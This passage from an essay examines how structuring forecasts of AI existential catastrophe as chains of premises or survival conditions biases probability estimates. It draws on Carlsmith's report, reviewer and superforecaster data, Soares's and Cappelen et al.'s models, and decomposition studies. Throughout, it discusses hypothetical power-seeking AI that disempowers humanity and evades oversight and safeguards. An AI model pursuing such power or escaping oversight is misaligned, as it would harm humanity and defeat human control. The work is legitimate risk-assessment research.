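| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% |
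| Unsafe systems disempower humanity on a scale that is an existential catastrophe | 20% |

These multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the 5.1% from the six premises. Every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter version should be at least as likely. The difference is far too small to matter for numbers this rough, but it is in the opposite direction to what the multiple-stage argument implies.

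That is still weak evidence against the argument, because Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. A better test would be to give the three-premise version to people who had never seen the longer one.

Reluctance to give extreme answers can explain little of his low total. Suppose it moved each answer the same fraction of the way from his real belief to 50%. That fraction can be at most a tenth, because otherwise his 95% for the last premise would imply a belief above 100%. Correcting for a shift of one tenth raises the product only to 5.6%, partly because it lowers his two 40% estimates. If the 5% is much too low, the main reason must be something else, such as too little updating between premises or mistakes about AI.

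Carlsmith also pointed out that using few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. The last premise of his short version combines widespread damage, a permanent loss of human power, and the judgment that this loss would be a catastrophe. Someone who answers 50% may be thinking of only one of these. This is a fair reply, since people in the marble experiments greatly overestimated the probability of joint events. Carlsmith thought a version with many more premises might be valuable, though he did not write one.

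### Soares's estimate of 77%

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the three shorter premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought that was probably too low, because he might not have fully corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy and because some catastrophes would not fit the premises.

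Soares then filled in the six-premise version to see whether more premises would lower his answer. He answered off the cuff, rounding to the nearest 5%, and gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He was certain about the incentives and that a loss of human power would be a catastrophe, so for him the two versions covered almost the same futures. The eight-point fall is therefore a rare case of one person giving different probabilities for nearly the same event because of how a model divided it.

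But Soares had predicted the fall before he chose the numbers, and rounding could explain about half of it. In the short version, he gave 95% to everything after the alignment problem. Split equally between two premises, that would be about 97.5% each, halfway between 95% and 100%, the two answers his rounding allowed. He chose 95% for both. The rest of the fall comes from the difficulty of alignment, to which he gave 90% after just giving it 95%.

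Soares's general objection is that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will say something near 50% at every stage. That gives a total of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, with six stages and 1 in 8, or 12.5%, with three. He noted that Carlsmith's 5% was strikingly close to the geometric mean of these numbers, 4.4%, but that seems to be a coincidence. Carlsmith's six-premise total is more than three times 1.6%, and his three-premise total is little more than a third of 12.5%. He did not give a much higher total with three premises than with six, as somebody who always answered near 50% would have.

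Soares and Carlsmith disagreed mostly about AI, not about arithmetic. Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's on the same three premises. His estimates are higher by a factor of 1.3 for whether the systems can be built at all, 2.7 for the difficulty of alignment, and 4.8 for what happens afterwards. Soares thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so humanity might never get a warning. He also expected people to waste any warning they did get, as he thought they had wasted the one from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replied that a failed AI attack that killed 50 million people would provoke bans and intense international cooperation.

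In his replies, printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith argued that some claims do consist of many separate parts. His example is a prediction that lightning will strike someone while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. Anyone judging this claim should estimate the parts and multiply. In his view, a good model divides a claim where its real uncertainties lie and makes any cause the stages share a separate premise. For Trump's nomination, such a premise might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggested sudden progress, general incompetence in society's response, or Yudkowsky being right about AI in general.

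This advice is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever builds the model. Carlsmith thought that the arrival of the technology, the difficulty of alignment and humanity's failure to cope were clearly separate questions, while Soares thought that once the first parts of a pessimistic story had come true, the rest would be much more likely. Carlsmith was already leaning toward Soares's view on the fifth premise. He said he had been considering a higher probability for it, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely linked to worlds where humans lose power than he had assumed.

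### Twelve reviewers and their totals

Carlsmith collected reviews from 12 people, including Soares, and published their probabilities in a table. The last column was for an overall probability of doom by 2070, which reviewers did not have to calculate from the premises. Most of the overall figures still match the product of the reviewer's premise probabilities.

| Reviewer | Product of the premises | Stated total |
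|---|---|---|
| Soares | 77% (three premises) | more than 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous reviewer 1 | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous reviewer 2 | incomplete | less than 0.001% |

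For nine of the 12 people, the stated total matches the product, apart from rounding. These nine almost certainly multiplied rather than estimating the total directly. Thorstad's total, for example, amounts to a 1 in 5 million chance of catastrophe, and nobody has an intuitive sense of how that differs from a 1 in 500,000 chance. We therefore can't tell from their totals what these nine people would have answered to a single question.

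Daniel Kokotajlo's total is the clearest exception. His premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65%. If all the extra probability came from catastrophes in which at least one premise is false, those would make up a third of the risk. If it was all a correction for updating too little, the correction would be modest, raising the average probability of his premises from 87% to 93%. Kokotajlo's review raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, so he may have added the extra 21 points because he accepted Yudkowsky's argument, in which case his total is not evidence for that argument.

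Eli Lifland gave 30% for the scenario in the premises and 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way. These figures probably don't show a similar gap, because the larger one also covers events such as people misusing AI, so it should be higher even if he judged every premise perfectly. Lifland also objected to the model's focus on catastrophe and wanted more attention to "win conditions", the things that would have to go right.

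### Twenty-one superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review the report. In September 2022, a group of 21 superforecasters, 10 with expertise in AI and 11 without, each gave probabilities for the six premises and for the overall catastrophe.

Three people gave no usable total, with answers such as "well below 0.5%". Of the other 18 people, 13 gave totals that match the product of their six premise probabilities within rounding, four gave higher totals and one gave a lower total.

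| Forecaster | Answers for the six premises | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5%, 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15%, 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 91.5%, 89%, 49%, 0.054%, 29%, 78% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60%, 95%, 50%, 50%, 20%, 98% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85%, 95%, 100%, 100%, 20%, 99% | 16% | 12% |

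Expert 4's total is 700 times the product. This forecaster may not have treated the later questions as conditional, which would explain the gap more simply than the multiple-stage argument does. If 7%, 5% and 6% were meant as the overall chances of a trillion-dollar failure, of humanity losing power and of a catastrophe, a total of about 5% makes sense, and multiplying them counts the same doubts several times. Expert 9 may have done the same, since that forecaster's total of 15% equals their answer for humanity losing power. Catastrophes outside the premises are a poor explanation, since they would have to make up 97% of expert 9's risk and nearly all of expert 4's.

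A forecaster who made this misreading would not be conditioning at all, which is an extreme form of the mistake that worries Yudkowsky. Asking people to compare their answer with the product would easily catch it. Expert 10's gap is hard to interpret because the answers are averages of two sets, given for two definitions of one of the terms. That leaves one forecaster whose answer was somewhat above the product and one whose answer was somewhat below it.

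Across the 18 forecasters, the median stated total is 0.25% and the median product is 0.20%. The averages are further apart, at 2.6% and 1.6%, but without experts 4 and 9 they are 1.7% and 1.8%. The typical superforecaster's estimates therefore show no sign of a downward bias from multiplying, although most of the forecasters presumably multiplied to get their stated total.

The answers also don't fit Soares's picture of people retreating to 50%. The 20 forecasters who answered every premise gave 120 answers, of which 37 were at most 5% or at least 95%. Their answers for the trillion-dollar failure alone ranged from 0.001% to 100%. Most of the products are well below the 1.6% that six answers of 50% would give, because many forecasters gave very low probabilities to the fourth and fifth premises. A pull toward 50% would have made those low answers too high.

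### Why medians do not multiply

After the individual reviews, Good Judgment put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another. Other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could update their answers one last time in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of individual reviews, 2022 | Final median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
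| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

A product of medians can differ from the median product even when every forecaster is coherent, so comparing the product with the stated probability gives only weak evidence for or against the multiple-stage argument. The final column seems to support the argument, since the stated probability is about five times the product, but the 2022 column shows the opposite, with a product about three times the stated probability.

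Two invented panels of three forecasters show how. In each panel, all three multiply their own answers correctly.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Third forecaster | Product of the medians | Median product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 90% × 10% = 9% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 10% × 90% = 9% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 9% |
| Panel B | 90% × 40% = 36% | 40% × 90% = 36% | 40% × 40% = 16% | 40% × 40% = 16% | 36% |

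The median for each stage can come from a different person, so multiplying the medians may combine answers that no one person gave. In panel A, two people each strongly doubt a different stage, and neither doubt affects the medians. In the 2022 reviews, people also doubted different premises. Expert 8 was certain that safe systems would be much harder to build but gave the trillion-dollar failure a 1 in 100,000 chance, while a non-expert gave the first premise 5% and the second 60%.

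For the 2022 reviews, anyone can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median. Calculated this way, the two medians are close, at 0.20% and 0.25%. The public table gives only medians for the 2023 round, so the fivefold gap there could come from bias, from multiplying medians instead of individual answers, or from different people answering different questions.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 40%. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by then, losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, or 12 times the product of the six final medians. A coherent forecaster could easily give the AGI question a higher probability, because it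 allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen and doesn't require the AI to seek power. The gap therefore doesn't show that using fewer stages raised the estimate.

### A direct question about the bias

The superforecasters' survey also explained how a model with many premises might bias people toward low numbers. It then asked each person whether their estimate differed significantly from the probability they would have given if they had judged the outcome directly, and if so, in which direction.

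The answers would be useful, but the public table doesn't include them. It gives the probabilities and links to the 17 reviews that forecasters agreed to publish. The stated totals can partly substitute for the answers. The 13 forecasters whose totals match the product of their premise probabilities either had no different direct estimate or did not enter it as their total.

Even a complete set of answers would be hard to interpret. Forecasters had spent hours on the six premises before reaching the question, so they had to imagine what they would have said without them. The survey had also told them the expected direction of the bias. Someone who replied that their direct estimate would have been higher might have been reporting a real difference or repeating the theory they had just read. It would have been better to ask for the overall probability before showing anyone the premises.

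### Agreement between people and links between stages

The LessWrong post that attributed low estimates to correlation between stages found positive correlations for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises among Carlsmith's original reviewers. One reason to distrust this result is how the post filled in missing numbers. Soares had answered only three combined questions, so the post's author split his 95% answers evenly among the premises they covered, which gave him about 97% or 98% for five premises in a row. With only 11 reviewers in the calculation, one reviewer given consistently high numbers this way can noticeably strengthen many of the correlations.

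As another check, among the 20 superforecasters who answered every premise, rank correlations are positive for only 7 of the 15 pairs of premises, about what one would expect if there were no pattern. For example, forecasters who saw stronger incentives to build these systems tended to give a lower probability to a trillion-dollar failure. Whether one stage of an AI catastrophe makes another more likely cannot depend on who answers the survey, so the difference between the superforecasters and Carlsmith's reviewers is better explained by who was in each group. The reviewers included some of the best-known pessimists about AI as well as strong sceptics, and people like that tend to give high or low probabilities throughout.

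A lack of correlation between people's answers also wouldn't show that the stages are independent. Suppose six safeguards may all fail because the developer is careless, and everyone on a panel gives the correct, steadily rising probabilities that each will fail given that the earlier ones failed. The failures are strongly linked, but the panelists' answers don't correlate because they are all the same. To find out whether people condition properly, researchers would have to ask the same person about a later stage both with and without assuming the earlier ones.

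### What everyone had read first

None of these people gave an overall estimate before seeing the premises, and they knew Carlsmith's numbers, which were in the report they were reviewing. Three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's six answers (80%, 40% and 65%) are identical to Carlsmith's for the same premises. He may have agreed with those figures, or may have kept them because he had no strong objection. The superforecasters' 2022 medians were within five percentage points of Carlsmith's for the first two premises but far lower for the last three, so they did not copy him throughout.

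Carlsmith's estimate could also have discouraged people from giving higher ones. A participant in the separate 2022 tournament on existential risk suspected that people there had treated Toby Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith as the extreme view, and had not wanted to look more alarmed than that. This effect would lower both direct and multiplied estimates, so comparing them would not reveal it.

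People weren't randomly assigned to versions with six premises, three or none, so we can't tell from the data how much the structure changed their answers. Agreement between a person's direct estimate and the product of their premise probabilities doesn't show that either is accurate. A forecaster who updates too little at each stage and then multiplies to get the total will have two matching numbers that are both too low.

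Among Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters, six people gave a total probability above the product of their premise probabilities, and one gave a total below it. But Soares and Kokotajlo both thought the multiple-stage fallacy was real, experts 4 and 9 may have misread the questions, and expert 10 gave two sets of answers. Of the other two, one gave a total above the product and one gave a total below it. Even where the total was clearly higher, nobody knows which figure was closer to the truth.

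Carlsmith's reviewers disagree widely about the premises themselves. They all worked from the same argument, but their totals run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of nearly four million. Soares's two versions of his own estimate differ by a factor of only 1.1. Structure may affect other people's estimates more than it affected his, but no plausible correction for it would bring Thorstad's and Soares's estimates close together.

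More recent estimates do not provide the missing comparison. Adelstein's 2.6%, for example, is only the product of the probabilities he gave to five stages. Much of the later argument about Carlsmith's model has been about individual premises. One critic complained online that the model gave only an 80% chance that anybody would try to build AI agents. Another commenter replied that the premise was about strong incentives for a narrower kind of system, and put its probability at 90% to 95%. The commenter agreed, however, that the model suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy.

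Raising this premise to 95% would increase Carlsmith's product only from 5.1% to 6.1%. Someone who is now certain of the first two premises, because companies are already spending heavily on AI agents, would get 9.9% by multiplying his original figures for the other four. The same change to the superforecasters' final medians gives 0.3%. Progress in AI since 2021 can therefore settle the premises on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters mostly agreed, but their estimates of what happens once the systems exist would still differ more than thirtyfold.

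## Choosing whether catastrophe or survival is broken into steps

In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe happens only if six premises are all true, so doubting any of them lowers the estimated risk. If an analyst instead lists the steps needed for survival, doubts about those steps raise the estimate. Forecasters who give middling probabilities for each step will tend to get a low probability for whichever outcome needs many steps. But the two kinds of model also make different claims about how the world works, so choosing between them requires evidence about AI as well as about forecasters.

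### Four answers of 60%

Suppose an AI system has four safeguards, any one of which can prevent a catastrophe. A forecaster gives each safeguard a 60% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

Now suppose that four companies each build a dangerous AI system, and that a failure at any one of them is enough for a catastrophe. The forecaster gives each company a 60% chance of keeping its system safe if the earlier ones have done so. The chance of survival is now 13%, and the chance of catastrophe is 87%. The forecaster is more optimistic about each company than about each safeguard, since a company has only a 40% chance of failing. The chance of catastrophe is still higher because all four companies must succeed, whereas one working safeguard was enough.

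A coherent forecaster gets the same answer whether they break catastrophe or survival into steps. If catastrophe requires several failures together, a single success is enough for survival, and if survival requires several successes together, a single failure is enough for catastrophe. Engineers can therefore turn a fault tree into a "success tree", which shows how a system can avoid the failure. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* explains that they do this by replacing each basic event with its opposite and swapping the AND and OR gates. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says the two trees contain equivalent information. Someone who rewrote the four safeguards as successes, at 40% each, without changing the AND gate to an OR gate would get a 97% chance of catastrophe instead of 13%.

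Asking whether a safeguard will work instead of whether it will fail should therefore make little difference, even to people whose answers drift toward 50%. If they shift a 90% chance of failure to 80%, they should also shift a 10% chance of success to 20%, so the two answers still add up to 100%. The bias in the total depends on whether catastrophe or survival requires every step to happen. The table shows the totals for forecasters who judge four equally likely steps and move each answer a quarter of the way to 50%.

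| Underlying belief in catastrophe | Total if catastrophe needs four failures | Total if survival needs four successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 54% | 91% |

For a forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, the first model barely distorts the estimate, because each failure already has a probability near 50%. The second model distorts it badly, because each step toward survival should get 97% but the forecaster gives it 86%. Even with the weaker pull in Suleymanov's formula (λ at 0.7), the total risk would still be 26%.

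### Soares's list of things that must go right

Nate Soares argued for the second structure in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). People kept telling him that his predictions seemed to need an unlikely series of things to go wrong. He replied that survival needed many things to go right, and put the chance that misaligned AGI causes ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

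Soares lists about 15 conditions for survival in three groups. The first group concerns the state of the world. A workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster has to exist, a leading organisation has to accept it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not obstruct it. The second group is technical. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The third group concerns the organisation that builds AGI, which has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking.

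He had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he raised the objection himself. The conditions are correlated, because a civilisation able to meet one of them is probably able to meet others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity proves competent at handling AGI. If it does, each group of conditions has a 95% chance of working out, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each group therefore has an 18.5% chance overall, and multiplying three of these gives a 0.6% chance of survival. The correct figure, which accounts for the correlation, is 8.7%. With six such groups, the correct figure would fall only to 7.4%, but multiplying would give 0.004%.

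Soares makes the same point in words, saying that however many problems he adds, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His estimate therefore depends mainly on his low opinion of that competence, and much less on the number of problems he lists. His main evidence for this opinion is the American government's response to the coronavirus pandemic, including a ban on private testing. One critic thought the defence department would be more relevant to AGI and seemed much more competent, citing restrictions on exports of chip-making equipment to China.

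The same critic complained that the post states what Soares thinks has to happen without arguing for it, which leaves readers to judge the structure by intuition. That seems fair, although Soares offered the list only as a toy model to give people a feel for his view. Another commenter noted that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If people had a good chance of stopping one, survival would no longer require all the conditions. Rob Bensinger answered that evolution never selected humans for scientific ability, and that AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human play at Go after about three days of training. This is some reason to expect AI to surpass people at science, but defeating all of humanity is a different task, and a forecaster should estimate its probability separately.

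Soares also accepts that some conditions can substitute for others. Alex Lintz built a model around this idea in *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022). The pillars are technical alignment, careful deployment decisions, and coordination between developers. In his model, humanity needs 100 "points", which could come from fair success on all three pillars or from outstanding success on one and a little on the others.

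Substitution makes a large difference to the arithmetic. Suppose each pillar independently has a 10% chance of strong success, a 40% chance of partial success and a 50% chance of failure. If survival needs at least partial success on all three, its probability is 12.5%. If a strong success on any one pillar is also enough, it is 33.5%. (Lintz would usually require at least minimal progress on the other two.)

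### Lifland's win conditions

Eli Lifland proposed a related change when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. He wanted forecasters to estimate the chance that humanity reaches a "win condition" with AI. In strategy board games, players often aim for win conditions, positions that make them fairly confident of winning even though the game isn't over. Humanity might reach one if, for example, the major developers slowed down, used safe but weaker AI systems to catch dangerous ones, and did a lot of alignment research in the meantime.

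Lifland gave two reasons for thinking that Carlsmith's focus on catastrophe makes estimates too low. First, readers tend to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity, when they should ask whether anyone will deploy a system that does. If 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 88%, but a reader who pictures a typical developer will think of 10%. Second, people are reluctant to give such high answers, even when the number of developers justifies them.

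These mechanisms are plausible, but Lifland had no data on how much they affect people. His own probabilities for the six premises multiplied to 30%, so the format did not stop him from giving a high estimate.

Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future is too broad a question, because it depends on whether people misuse AI systems that work as intended, whether the future turns out mediocre without any obvious catastrophe, and whether something unrelated to AI destroys humanity. He agreed that his report could have emphasized more the need for a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the project, but thought forecasters still had to know which states would be stable enough to prevent obvious catastrophes.

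Engineering practice supports Carlsmith's choice to break catastrophe into steps. It is often easier to agree on what counts as a system failing than on what counts as success, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Dependable Systems Course* (2013). A target like Lifland's also creates a third possibility, in which humanity has neither won nor lost. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a secure position by 2070 and a 20% chance of catastrophe by then. In the remaining 50% of futures, the danger persists but nothing irreversible has happened. Counting those futures as losses would raise the estimated risk of catastrophe from 20% to 70%.

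### Four ways to survive, multiplied

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise could be false in two main ways, which gives four "survival stories".

| Survival story | How humanity survives | A main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
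| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI is progressing fast, and even millions of human-level systems could be dangerous |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would lead there | Each developer has a strong incentive to continue |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | AI systems and people compete for resources and control |
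| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | Small risks build up over thousands of years |

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent destruction. They consider a period of a few thousand years, and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through all four. They calculate this for several imagined forecasters, who assign each story a probability of succeeding if the earlier ones have failed.

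| Imagined forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%. It puts this person's estimate at 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32% (0.75⁴).

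Although the stories are about survival, the model has the same basic structure as Carlsmith's, because catastrophe happens only if every layer fails. Multiplying probabilities this way can still produce a substantial risk. But the forecasters in the table are imaginary, so the results show which totals are possible, not which ones real people would reach with this model.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because anyone who wants a lower figure has to be very confident about survival. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together need more than a 75% chance to bring the risk below 5%. But each of those figures covers two stories, so a forecaster needs much less confidence in any single one. Giving each of the four stories a 53% chance is enough to bring the risk below 5%. Someone who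 knows nothing about AI and answers "about half" four times will also land near 5%, so the case for a substantial risk depends on the specific obstacles to each story.

How those obstacles are described could also affect people's answers. Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. They also describe many ways each story could fail, and support theory predicts that naming plausible failures will often make failure seem more likely. A sceptic could try to lower the estimated chance of failure by describing in equal detail how each story could succeed.

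### An upper bound and a lower bound

Leonard Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, one of several replies published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, points out that humanity might survive even if all four stories fail. For example, many superhuman AI systems, none of them under human control, might stop one another from taking over. The four-story model would then overestimate the risk, so Dung suggests treating its result as an upper bound. A model like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because it leaves out catastrophes that don't fit its premises.

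Dung recommends using both methods and treating a lower bound above the upper bound as proof that at least one estimate is wrong. This check is useful, but the bounds are only as accurate as the answers for each step. The strong optimist's 0.01% would be a poor upper limit if the four answers of 90% were too high. The two models must also cover the same period. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, so it isn't directly comparable with a risk spread over thousands of years.

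Dung argues that adding a fifth story called "any other way to survive" would not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. The car experiments support this worry, since people gave far too little probability to "other" when the tree omitted common faults.

In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that the result is in principle an upper bound, and are happy to add a story about many competing AI systems. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the problem to predicting whether a friend will miss a party because of illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. A host who has estimated these risks well can predict attendance fairly accurately, because other reasons are unlikely. However, hosts have seen many friends miss parties, while nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely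 powerful AI. A fifth story with a 50% chance would halve every total in the table, bringing the moderate optimist's down to 3.1%. But if the forecaster had already counted such scenarios under oversight, the total shouldn't change.

Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), raised a problem in the other direction. Widespread use of AI could gradually weaken society, much as banks can weaken a financial system until a small shock brings it down. A technical plateau would not guarantee survival, because AI systems of limited ability could still do fatal damage over time. If so, the four-story model may not give an upper bound either.

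Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI systems able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would be too powerful for this to count as a technical plateau. That keeps the model consistent but makes the first question harder. A forecaster who expects progress to stall soon still has to consider whether existing AI systems could cause extinction that slowly, and should probably give the technical plateau a lower chance.

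### How many developers, and how many chances

Both structures can be right at different levels. A single AI system may have to get past several safeguards to cause a catastrophe, while humanity has to survive every system. Suppose each system has four safeguards, and each safeguard has a 30% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is 0.8%. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least one gets through is 56%. If all 100 share the same weaknesses, so that they get through together or not at all, that chance is still 0.8%.

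So it matters how many developers people would have to restrain and how similar their systems are. Researchers can study some of this before any catastrophe, for example by measuring how long rivals take to match the leading system. Cappelen and colleagues note that the specialised chips used to train large AI models are scarce and very hard to make, which could help governments keep the number of developers small.

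Another question is whether one success protects everyone. Imagine five developers, each with an independent 60% chance of building a safe system.

| What survival requires | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| All five build safe systems | 8% |
| The first to finish builds a safe system, which then stops or protects the others | 60% |
| Any one of them builds a safe system in time to protect everyone | 99% |

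*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives reasons to fear something close to the first row. If AI improves fairly slowly, the owner of the first safe AGI could stop others from building one only through risky or violent action. If nobody takes such action, AGI spreads, and whoever attacks first probably wins. On that view, even making every system do what its owner wants might not prevent catastrophe.

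Amadori also argues, in *The Three Filters*, that survival needs several successes, because any plan has to avoid war between nuclear powers, misaligned AI that kills everyone, and permanent rule by whoever controls a superintelligence. Amadori works for ControlAI, which campaigns for international limits on AI. Amadori doubts that rival AI systems would keep one another in check for long, because a small lead in AI tends to grow. But Amadori traces all three dangers largely to the same race between countries and companies. An agreement that ended the race would reduce all three, so multiplying the chances of surviving each one as if they were independent would give too low a figure.

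People can partly test the assumption of a growing lead by watching whether the gap between leading developers and their rivals widens or closes. It is much harder to tell in advance whether the owner of a safe system would use it to protect everyone.

The structure also depends on whether people can correct failures. Suppose AI systems cause 20 serious incidents, and the first has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the rest are equally dangerous, humanity has a 12% chance of surviving all 20. If people learn enough from each incident to halve the risk of the next, the chance is 81%. If the first incident leads to a ban that removes the danger, the chance is 90%.

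Societies have learned quickly from some accidents and slowly from others. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that a few nuclear accidents made it much harder to build reactors. Yet road accidents kill more than a million people a year without leading to a ban on cars. Smaller AI incidents should provide more direct evidence. If developers fix the causes and the fixes still work on stronger systems, catastrophe probably requires several failures in a row. If each new generation of AI fails in ways that the old fixes don't prevent, survival looks more like passing a long series of separate tests.

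## Elicitation designs that reduce dependence on structure

An analyst who can't tell which diagram of an AI catastrophe is right can still choose how to ask for the probabilities. Some procedures change what people see before they answer, and some formulas correct the answers afterwards. Most of these remedies reduce the influence of a model's structure without removing it, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from questions with checkable answers.

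### When breaking up a question improves accuracy

Breaking a question into parts can make the answer much more or much less accurate, as MacGregor and Armstrong found in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). They had 280 people estimate quantities such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some estimated the quantity directly, while others estimated its components, which the researchers then multiplied. The table shows average errors for six of the ten problems as ratios, so 2 means an answer twice or half the correct one.

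| Quantity | Error of direct estimates | Error of multiplied estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Multiplying people's estimates of components helped with five of the six problems whose answers were in the millions or billions, and hurt with three of the four whose answers were smaller. People have little feel for very large numbers, and good components let them avoid estimating one directly. But people disagreed about each component of the Argentine question as much as about the total, so multiplying made their errors worse. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest trying a question on about 20 people first, and asking it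 directly if their direct answers agree more closely than their answers for the components.

Donald MacGregor later reviewed 15 tests from three studies. According to Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, he found that decomposition reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high. In his review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, he warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. If a forecaster sets the probability of each of six stages a fifth too high, the product is about three times the correct value. If the errors are independent and of the same size, some cancel and the product is typically off by about half.

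Decomposition can also reduce random error, the small differences between answers when the same person answers the same question twice. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer derived the random error of a combined estimate from the characteristics of its components. For example, an analyst can divide a question according to whether some other event B happens:

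P(disaster) = P(B) × P(disaster given B) + P(not B) × P(disaster given not B)

Suppose every answer has a typical random error of 10 percentage points and B has a 50% chance. If B changes the probability of disaster by 20 points, the combined estimate has an error of about 7 points. If B changes it by 80 points, the error is about 11 points, slightly more than the 10 from asking directly, because an error in the probability of B now has a much larger effect on the result.

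*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) compared this method with direct assessment by testing graduate business students on 32 general knowledge questions. The combined answers were more accurate, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. Part of the gain seems to have come from moderating answers that were too extreme, since the formula takes a weighted average. Multiplying answers along a chain of stages doesn't moderate them in this way. Using more than one conditioning event may or may not help. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) identifies cases where this kind of decomposition is never worthwhile, always worthwhile, or worthwhile only near the best number of events.

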